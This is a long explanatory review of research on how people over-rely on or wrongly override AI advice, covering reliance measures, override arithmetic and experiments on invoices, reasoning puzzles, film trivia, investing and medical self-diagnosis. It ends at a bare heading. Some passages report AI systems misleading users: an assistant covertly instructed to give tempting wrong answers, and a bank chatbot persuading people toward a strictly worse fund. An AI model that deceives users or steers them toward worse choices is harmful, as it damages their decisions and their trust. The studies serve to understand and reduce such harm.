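# Over-reliance on AI advice, and designs that encourage users to disagree

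## Accepting and rejecting machine advice: the terms and the arithmetic

An advisory system is software that recommends an answer or action but leaves the decision to a person. The term covers both the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from rules taken from human specialists, and today's AI assistants, the chatbots that people ask about symptoms, contracts and computer code. These systems are often right and sometimes wrong, and users can seldom tell which from the answer alone.

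Suppose a clerk at a small firm pastes each doubtful email from the accounts inbox into an AI assistant, which labels it genuine or fraudulent. She then pays the invoice or deletes the message. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as when the assistant labels a fake invoice genuine and she pays it. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice, as when it correctly labels a supplier's invoice genuine and she deletes it anyway. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. An override is any decision that goes against the assistant's advice, whether or not it turns out well. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms in the same way and connects them with older research on automation, which called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

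Appropriate reliance requires the user to tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) report in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that some earlier writers on automation judged reliance by its results instead. On that view, if a machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, always accepting the machine's advice is appropriate. This policy is sensible for someone who cannot spot the machine's errors, but it also makes the person's judgement unnecessary.

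Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. This habit can lead to over-reliance. A clerk who never checks an email's sender address because the assistant has already given an answer shows automation bias, even when the answer is right. She can also accept wrong advice without this bias, if she inspects an email carefully but misjudges it.

### Measuring what users do

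Suppose the clerk handles 20 doubtful emails. For each she writes down her own answer, then reads the advice, then decides.

| Her first answer | The advice | Her final answer | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 9 |
| wrong | right | right | 3 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 2 |
| right | wrong | right | 2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 |

The assistant was right on 14 emails and wrong on 6. The simplest measures don't use her first answer. She accepted wrong advice 4 of the 6 times she received it (67%) and rejected right advice 2 of 14 times (14%). Her final answer matched the advice on 16 of the 20 emails, a share of 80%, which researchers call the agreement fraction.

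But agreement is weak evidence of reliance. On the two emails in the last row, she would have been fooled without any assistant. To separate influence from coincidence, many researchers use the arrangement in the table, called a judge-advisor system, in which the person answers, receives advice, and answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. Her reliance therefore has to be measured on the nine emails where she and the assistant disagreed. She changed her answer on five of them, a switch rate of 56%.

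The switch rate still counts good and bad changes of mind together, so Schemmer and colleagues split it into two measures. "Relative AI reliance" is how often users switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The clerk did so in 3 of 5 cases, or 60%. "Relative self-reliance" is how often users keep their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. The clerk did so in 2 of 4 cases, or 50%.

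The same behaviour gives the clerk three different over-reliance rates, depending on the denominator. Her rate is 67% of all the wrong advice she received, counting every time she accepted it, and 50% if only the cases in which her first answer was right and the advice was wrong are counted. It is 22% under a formula listed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), which divides the number of right answers she changed to wrong ones by all nine disagreements. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in that paper, ten count every acceptance of wrong advice, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues in leaving out cases of initial agreement, and two classify all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the machine's influence helped or harmed. These differences alone make results from different experiments hard to compare.

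Researchers also disagree about when reliance as a whole is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible tests. The first is whether the user accepts advice more often than the advice is right. The clerk does, since she accepts 80% of the advice and only 70% of it is right. The second is whether the user accepts wrong advice more readily than right advice, and the clerk does not (67% against 86%). The third is whether wrong advice overturns the user's right answers more often than right advice corrects the user's wrong ones. For the clerk it does not (50% against 60%), so she relies too much by the first test but not by the other two.

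Comparing how often users accept advice with how often it is right is the least informative test, because the two rates can match whether users decide well or badly. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of ten two-option decisions in which the advice is right on seven. A user who accepts exactly seven recommendations may get ten, eight, six or four decisions right, depending on which seven they accept.

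For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which Eckhardt and colleagues give as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the clerk guesses that a repair should cost 200 euros, sees the assistant's figure of 300 and settles on 250, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight measures only how far she moved toward the advice, so it would still be 0.5 if the fair price were 180 and she had moved away from it.

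Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking for a first answer because many real decisions contain no such step, and because people may cling to a guess once they have made it. They prefer to study users who see the advice from the start. But 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined collect a first answer. The same number recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks remote from their own work. A second review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that the research largely overlooks realistic decisions.

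All these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot may give arguments for both options, or support a recommendation with one sound reason and one invented one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask whether a user who accepts the argument but not the recommendation has relied on the system, which cannot be settled with the older measures. A long exchange may also have no single moment of decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output remains in the user's final text, recording whether users open the sources, and planting known errors to see whether reliance falls when the output is wrong. Unlike the planted-error test, the amount of remaining text is not tied to whether the output is correct, since a user may rightly copy a correct paragraph whole.

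### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

For a long time, researchers mainly asked people whether they trusted a system, which is much easier than recording what they do with its advice. But trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending because it has let him down before, but who still bases a sentence on it because he has no alternative or wants to share the responsibility. Conversely, someone who generally trusts an adviser may decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

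An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues suggests that people's reliance on AI advice can change without a change in the trust they report, so a trust questionnaire can miss the difference. In the experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. The two groups reported almost the same trust on a seven-point scale, 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. Yet after a wrong first answer, people without the highlighting followed correct advice 29.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for people with it. This difference is borderline statistically significant, so its size is uncertain.

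A trust score also doesn't show whether the advice was right, which we need to know to measure over-reliance. A clerk may give the assistant six out of seven because it usually agrees with her, including when both are wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends judging AI support by performance and recovery from errors as well as by confidence and trust.

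### When an override pays

The percentages don't show that the clerk would have done equally well by accepting every answer without reading a single email. She got 14 of the 20 emails right, and accepting every answer would have given the same score, because she overruled the assistant four times, twice rightly and twice wrongly.

The general rule follows from the same count. In a task with two options, rejecting an answer means choosing the other one. Every rejection of wrong advice therefore gains a correct decision, and every rejection of right advice loses one. Let p be the share of advice that is right. Let w be the rate at which the user rejects wrong advice and r the rate at which she rejects right advice. Compared with accepting everything, she gains (1 − p) × w and loses p × r. She comes out ahead only if the gain is larger, that is, if

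w / r > p / (1 − p).

The left side measures how well the user tells wrong advice from right. The right side depends only on the advice, and it rises steeply as the advice improves. At p = 0.70, the user must reject wrong advice at more than 2.33 times the rate at which she rejects right advice. The clerk rejected 2 of 6 wrong recommendations and 2 of 14 right ones, which gives the same ratio, so she only broke even.

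At p = 0.70, 100 cases contain 70 right recommendations and 30 wrong ones. A user who rejects 40% of the wrong advice corrects 12 decisions. If she also rejects 20% of the right advice, she gets 14 other decisions wrong and ends with 68 correct, two fewer than if she had accepted everything. If she rejects only 10% of the right advice, she gets 7 wrong that way and ends with 75 correct.

| Advice right (of 100) | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Her ratio | Ratio needed | Correct decisions |
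|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40% | 20% | 2 | 2.33 | 68 |
| 70 | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2.33 | 75 |
| 95 | 40% | 10% | 4 | 19 | 87.5 |

In the bottom row, the same user has the same skill but gets better advice, with only 5 recommendations wrong. She corrects 2 of these but wrongly overturns 9.5 of the 95 right ones, so her judgement now results in 7.5 fewer correct decisions, where before it added five. To gain anything while still rejecting 40% of the wrong advice, she would have to reject no more than about 2% of the right advice. As advisory systems improve, users therefore need to be better at telling right advice from wrong just to avoid making the results worse.

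A user who rejects too much advice is also certain to do worse than the advice alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that this happens when she accepts less than 40% of advice that is 70% accurate, however well she chooses what to reject. Out of 100 recommendations, she rejects more than 60, but only 30 are wrong, so she rejects more than 30 correct ones and makes more mistakes than the advice does. If the advice is 90% accurate, she must accept at least 80% of it to have any chance of matching its accuracy.

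The rule treats all errors as equally harmful, which is seldom true in real decisions. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the required ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier value, so at p = 0.95 it is 1.9 instead of 19. The user in the bottom row is then right to keep overriding the system, even though she makes more mistakes than it would. Whether people should overrule a very accurate adviser therefore depends partly on how much harm its rare errors do.

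### Rejecting wrong advice and still getting it wrong

Two options flatter the user, since knowing that the advice is wrong amounts to knowing the answer. A doctor who rightly doubts a suggested diagnosis still has to find the correct one. Let q be the chance that a user who has rejected wrong advice goes on to answer correctly. If rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong answer, the condition becomes

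w / r > p / ((1 − p) × q).

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.70, the required ratio doubles to 4.67. The user who scored 75 by rejecting 40% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice now corrects 6 decisions instead of 12, and still gets 7 wrong that the advice had right. Her score falls to 69, slightly below the 70 she would get by accepting everything.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) reports this kind of result for the expert systems and decision support programs of the 1980s. The 2013 date is that of an online copy, and the latest dated work the paper cites is from 1988. In its hypothetical example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. Knowing that the aid is fallible, the user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but she cannot tell good ones from bad. Considering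 the advice takes time, so when she rejects it and solves the problem herself, she is right only 40% of the time. Her overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is lower than the aid's accuracy and lower than her own without the aid.

The argument does not depend on the assumed drop to 40%. Even if she kept her 60% accuracy after rejecting advice, she would reach 0.65 overall, still below the aid's 0.70. The assumption that she cannot tell good advice from bad is more contestable. Lehner and colleagues defend it by saying that otherwise the weaker problem solver would outperform the stronger one before working on the problem. This seems too strong. Spotting a bad answer can be easier than producing a good one, and the user may know something that the aid does not, as when the clerk remembers that the supplier changed banks last month.

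They then relax this assumption. If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong, her accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.66. They present this as more than making up for the accuracy lost by considering the advice. It does exceed her unaided 0.60, but it remains below the 0.70 she would get by accepting everything. In their model, a user who rejects right advice may still reach the right answer, with a 40% chance of success after any rejection. Even so, when the advice is right 70% of the time, she would have to reject wrong advice at more than 3.5 times the rate at which she rejects right advice to do better than accepting everything, and her ratio is 2.33.

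A user who is very good at telling right advice from wrong does better. If the aid is right 55% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice, her accuracy is 68%, which is higher than both the aid's accuracy and the 60% she achieves alone.

The user can also discriminate by judging her own ability rather than the advice. Suppose the aid is again right 70% of the time, and she can predict in 70% of cases whether she would solve a problem unaided. She answers alone when she expects to succeed and otherwise accepts the advice without deliberating. Assuming the prediction takes no time, her accuracy is 0.74, higher than either she or the aid achieves alone.

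None of this holds if the user is right only when the aid is also right. Then q is zero, overriding wrong advice never produces a correct answer, and her accuracy cannot exceed the aid's. Lehner and colleagues raise this possibility for expert systems built to imitate human specialists, since these systems may be right in the same cases as their users. They also claim that such overlap lowers the accuracy of a user with an aid, but their numbers do not support this. They compare a result of 0.67 with 0.68, which comes from a different example, when the correct comparison is with 0.66.

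Users can learn to tell good advice from bad if the system's errors follow a pattern. If the errors are random, Schemmer and colleagues point out, a user can do no better than follow whichever is right more often, herself or the system. Lehner and colleagues propose teaching users roughly how the aid works, and they cite an earlier experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system improved performance dramatically. They also propose that the aid flag cases where its advice is unreliable, for instance because much of the data is missing, and that users learn about the biases that make people overconfident.

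### Designs that produce more disagreement

A design that makes users disagree more, but not more selectively, can therefore lower accuracy. In the earlier example, the user rejects 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice at p = 0.70, and gets 75 cases in 100 right. If an interface adds 20 percentage points to both rejection rates, she corrects 18 of the AI's errors but rejects 21 of its right answers, and her score falls to 67. Her over-reliance still drops by a third, from 18 accepted errors to 12, so the design would look successful in a study that reported only over-reliance.

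The test applies to the overrides that the design adds. If the interface had doubled the rates at which she rejected wrong and right advice, to 80% and 20%, she would have corrected 24 decisions and spoiled 14, and her score would have risen to 80. When the advice is right 70% of the time, users must reject at least 2.33 more percentage points of the wrong advice for each extra point of the right advice they reject, or their score will fall. When the advice is right 95% of the time, they must reject at least 19 more points of the wrong advice.

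Experiments have found designs that lead users to reject both more wrong advice and more correct advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate, arguing against a position regardless of its merits, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the same trade-off for explanations shown with confidence scores.

How far an experiment's result generalizes also depends on the accuracy of the advice. The AI that Schemmer and colleagues used for hotel reviews was right 86% of the time, but they picked the reviews so that participants saw right and wrong advice in equal numbers, which is a reasonable way to collect enough errors to study. When half the advice is right, overriding improves a user's accuracy if she rejects wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, but when 86% is right, the rate must be more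 than six times as high. A design that raises accuracy in an experiment with evenly split advice could therefore reduce it in ordinary use, at the AI's usual accuracy.

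## Users who accept advice without checking it

Many people act on an answer as soon as they have read it, because they trust the system, want to save time, or can't think of anything to check. They differ from the user described in the override condition, who considers each recommendation and then accepts or rejects it.

### How checking stops

A clerk pastes an email into an AI assistant to check whether it is genuine, before she has read it closely. Within seconds the assistant labels it "genuine", and she has not yet formed her own opinion. If she had already noticed something odd, the label would have conflicted with her impression, and she might have looked again. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, explain this with an older theory of reasoning, in which people start to think carefully when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. An answer that arrives early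 enough can keep them from doing either.

The assistant also justifies its label in clear, confident sentences, and readers easily mistake the feeling of understanding them for evidence that they are right. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes, quoted in the Romanian outlet Digi24's *Utilizatorii serviciilor de inteligență artificială consideră că pe ei îi face mai deștepți*, attributes the feeling to "processing fluency": chatbots answer exactly what people ask and break information into small pieces, so users feel that their minds are working well. Heyes's explanation is plausible, but it is not a test of whether smoother wording makes people check less. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen found that most language models, the programs behind chatbots, give financial advice in a confident and friendly tone. The models add stock reminders that users should do their own research,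 which do little to help someone without the time or skill to do it.

A clerk can accept the AI's label on an emailed invoice with one click. To check the label, she would have to compare the sender's address with earlier invoices or phone the supplier. That would take minutes, and skipping it may never lead to a loss.

Past success makes checking seem pointless. Suppose an assistant seems to have been right about a clerk's last 20 emails. An assistant that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so the run is weaker evidence than it feels. If she didn't check those emails, it is no evidence at all, because an unnoticed error looks the same as a right answer. Once she stops checking, she keeps seeing apparent successes, and her confidence grows without any new information.

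### When a check is worth its cost

Accepting an answer unchecked can still be sensible. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

e × L > c.

Suppose 2 in 100 invoices that the assistant labels genuine are fake, and phoning a supplier takes five minutes of the clerk's time, worth 2 euros. For a 40-euro invoice, the expected loss is 0.02 × 40 = 0.80 euros, so the call costs more than it saves. For a 400-euro invoice, the expected loss is 8 euros, so she should phone. The cost of the call equals the expected loss when the invoice is for c / e = 2 / 0.02 = 100 euros.

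This assumes that the call always exposes a fake. If calls expose only half of the fakes, each call is worth half as much, and she should phone only for invoices above 200 euros. A design that lowers c, such as an explanation the user can verify at a glance, makes more checks worthwhile.

The relevant e is the chance of error in the case at hand, which may be far from the average. If one in five emails announcing new bank details is fake, a call is worth making for any invoice above 10 euros. It is reasonable for the clerk to save most of her effort by phoning only about these emails and about large invoices.

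Skipping the check becomes a mistake when she underestimates e or L, or when someone else bears the loss. If she counts only her own five minutes, she will skip the call on the 400-euro invoice too, which costs her employer 8 euros on average to save 2 euros of her time. The rule also leaves out what she learns from checking. Unless she checks a few low-value invoices now and then, she can't find out whether e is still 2%, for instance after the fraudsters have changed their methods.

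Some investment data suggest that users can get worse results when they intervene. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman of 3,141 conversations between investors and an AI adviser built on ChatGPT models. They measured results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return above a safe rate by its volatility. Over two quarters, each extra message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, and naming a particular stock or fund was associated with a 9.5% lower ratio. The portfolios that investors bought also had lower ratios than those they didn't buy, because they were riskier without earning more.

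These are correlations, and people who wanted more risk may have written more. Asking for a favourite stock also differs from checking the advice. But the investors made the final decision on every purchase, and on average they chose the riskier portfolios.

### Experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem. They also consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, a term they use for particular errors, because someone who surrenders stops deliberating altogether. They accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

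The participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. An assistant based on GPT-4o appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. Participants could consult it or ignore it before typing their own answer.

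In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory, 238 with the assistant and 121 without. Participants with the assistant opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

People without the AI assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident, scoring 77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Their confidence did not reliably fall when they happened to get more questions on which the assistant was wrong.

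The 79.8% figure overstates how much the AI misled people. Its wrong answer was the one the question already tempts people to give, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of those who "followed" the assistant would therefore have made the same mistake without it, but Shaw and Nave cannot identify them because they did not collect a first answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because access to the assistant was random. This average fall of 14 points includes questions on which participants never opened the chat.

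The experiments also don't show what participants were thinking. A person who accepted the answer "10 cents" without thinking and a person who checked it badly both count as having surrendered. Participants in this first experiment lost nothing by answering wrongly, so L in the cost-benefit rule was close to zero, and even a few seconds of arithmetic may not have seemed worthwhile.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds to answer each question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right.

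| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people worse at replacing the assistant's wrong answers with correct ones, but it did not make them follow wrong answers more often. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer in 73.2% of cases, corrected it in 19.7%, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1%. Under time pressure, they corrected it in only 6.2% of cases and rejected it without giving the correct answer in 13.8%. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong, so part of this change may come from people who ran out of time.

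Combining payment with feedback had a larger effect. Participants who received both rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that received neither, and they also rejected fewer of the right ones. They were therefore more selective, rejecting wrong answers at 5.4 times the rate of right ones, compared with 1.6 times in the other group.

Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Feedback shows people that the assistant makes mistakes, but it is rare in everyday life. Someone who takes bad advice on a contract may find out years later or never. The treatment also raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on a question that participants answered without AI. Some of the extra rejections may therefore come from people working harder on the questions, with no change in how they regarded the assistant.

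Even so, participants with payment and feedback accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The assistant was wrong about half the time, so a check that always led to the right answer would have earned them at least 10 cents on average. That is 30 seconds' pay at 12 dollars an hour. Adding up the prices of a bat and a ball takes less time than that, so saving effort doesn't fully explain why participants accepted wrong answers. They had no warning that the assistant would be wrong so often, and some may have checked without seeing the mistake.

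Whether frequent use of an assistant is a bad policy depends on how accurate the assistant is. In the second experiment, without a time limit, people who used it at least twice got 80.0% right when it was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong. It was wrong half the time, so they averaged about 50%, while people who used it once or never got 51.5%. If it had been right 90% of the time and everyone had behaved the same way, the frequent users would have scored about 74%. People chose how much to use it, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

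### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but outside a test, people who are unsure can often decline to. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects that choice. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

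In the first experiment, participants consulted the AI live, and in the others they saw answers it had given earlier. The last three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
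|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (314 people) | no | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 (310) | no | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 3 (812) | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 (843) | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 (853) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right. Only the third experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence in that experiment was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

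Where money made people more willing to say "I don't know", as Marcoccia and colleagues expected, it did so by similar amounts with and without AI advice. They had expected the advice to weaken the effect. Money also led people to consult the AI slightly less, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. It improved the accuracy of people with AI, but they stayed well below people without it.

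Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. If the reported accuracy in the third experiment is a share of all six questions, paid participants with AI lost about 38 cents on average and those without it lost about 8 cents. Both groups would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" to every question.

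Yet the paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. Someone with a true 73.5% chance of being right gains 4.7 cents on average by answering, so most of these people chose sensibly given what they believed, but their estimate of e was wrong. A reminder to take more care might not have corrected it, because they already thought they had good reason to answer.

That estimate would have been more reasonable with another assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong, which separates the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. When they gave the same questions to newer commercial models, all of them failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know"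 answers decline as much when the advice is usually right. If they did, people would mostly benefit.

The scoring may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy on one question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The answer key accepts "a car", so a vague guess could count as correct, while someone who copied the AI's invented Fiat 500 had named the wrong model. This would not affect the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers, which appears in all five experiments.

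In IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro says that people usually move only part of the way toward a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The article notes that the paper has not yet passed peer review. His comparison is weaker than it sounds because none of the five experiments included a human adviser, and the older research he relies on mostly concerns estimates, which people can average, unlike a choice between two hairstyles. Many participants also probably had no opinion to start from.

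### Disliking AI and following it anyway

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, compared investment advice from AI and human advisers in a series of experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI. They then made an investment decision, received a recommendation from an adviser chosen at random, and could revise their decision, with real money to win or lose.

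Most participants disliked AI and preferred a human adviser. But they moved their decisions toward the recommendation by the same amount whether it came from an AI or a human. The researchers compare this with learning styles, where a person may prefer watching videos but learn more from reading. They also point out that young people both dislike AI more and use it more than older people do.

In two earlier experiments, Musso and Kappes (2023) followed people over repeated rounds of an investment game, with advice from an AI or a person. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds, and in the other, 578 people played 26.

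*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three investment experiments with 1,176 people, who followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's.

Following an AI as much as a person may be right if their advice is equally good, so equal influence doesn't establish over-reliance. A stronger test is whether people follow an AI that recommends a plainly worse option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of right choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to persuade also steered people's choices, but less strongly.

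The chatbot remained just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Under the cost-benefit rule, they should have checked its advice more, because an adviser with something to sell is more likely to recommend the wrong product, and checking could have led them to the better fund. The participants who chose the worse fund on the chatbot's advice either didn't raise their estimate of the chance that the advice was wrong or didn't act on that estimate.

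### Why trust is only part of the explanation

Distrusting AI gives people some protection from automation bias, but not complete protection, because over-trust is not the only cause. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher trust in AI consulted the assistant more and followed its wrong answers more often. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in trust, which is roughly the difference between an average participant and one more trusting than five-sixths of the group. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

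Participants who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were much less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers in the first experiment, but not in the second. With all the experiments combined, people who did well on that test and people who said they enjoy demanding thinking corrected the AI's mistakes more often. People who dislike leaving questions open followed the AI's answers more readily in the first experiment, the only one that measured this trait.

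These results show who rejects wrong answers, which is not quite the same as who checks them. Someone good at such puzzles may see the mistake immediately, while someone else may check the answer carefully and still miss it. People who enjoy thinking also opened the chat less often in the first experiment, so part of their advantage came from not seeing the wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked anything up.

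How much people rely on advice also depends on the situation. The payments in the "I don't know" experiments changed how often people sought advice and how often they were right, although the advice stayed the same. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this with a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people relied less on automated aids when they had to answer for their accuracy. Trust may also have changed in these cases, but a simpler explanation is that mistakes now had consequences for the people making them.

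Marcoccia and colleagues leave open three explanations for their results. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer they are given, or a fluent answer may suppress doubt that would otherwise make them pause. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Someone who trusts the AI too much needs better information about its errors, and someone who finds it convenient needs an easier way to check its answers or a stronger reason to do so. A person who feels no doubt is harder to help, because she won't look for a warning and may not read one that appears.

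## Users who bring the system a mistake

An assistant can reason correctly from what a user types and still give wrong advice. Suppose a clerk asks whether to pay an invoice but doesn't mention that she paid for the same goods last week. The assistant finds nothing suspicious and advises her to pay, so the firm pays twice. A wrong fact, such as a mistyped amount, can lead to the same kind of error.

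A user may use a term that the assistant understands differently. For example, she asks for the total of the invoices "for June", meaning those due in June, but the assistant adds up those dated June. She then sets aside the wrong amount of cash.

A user's question can contain a false belief. For example, a fraudster writes to a user that a supplier has changed banks. The user asks the assistant how to update the account number, and it explains the steps without asking whether the change is genuine. A user may also receive sound advice and overrule it because she overestimates her ability to spot fraud.

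If a user's message omits a fact, misreads a term or relies on a false belief, she could check every step of the assistant's reasoning and find no fault, because the error is in her own message. A user who wrongly overrides advice does so after receiving it, so better advice alone may not prevent that mistake.

### Missing facts in medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health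 Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Users with a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| Control group | about 48% at most | no significant difference from users with a model |

The 48% is an estimate based on the odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among users with a model. Each model alone did far better than either group.

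The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with about 95% when they received the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out information needed for a correct answer. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

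The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Roughly half or more of the correct suggestions then failed to reach the users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than by picking from the model's suggestions at random. A fuller first message would have helped with the information users left out, but not with their poor selection.

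The trial was in autumn 2024, and today's models are stronger. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores will carry over to real users, and their data offer some support for this. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Developers who test only with simulated patients would therefore overestimate how well people do.

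### Clarifying questions

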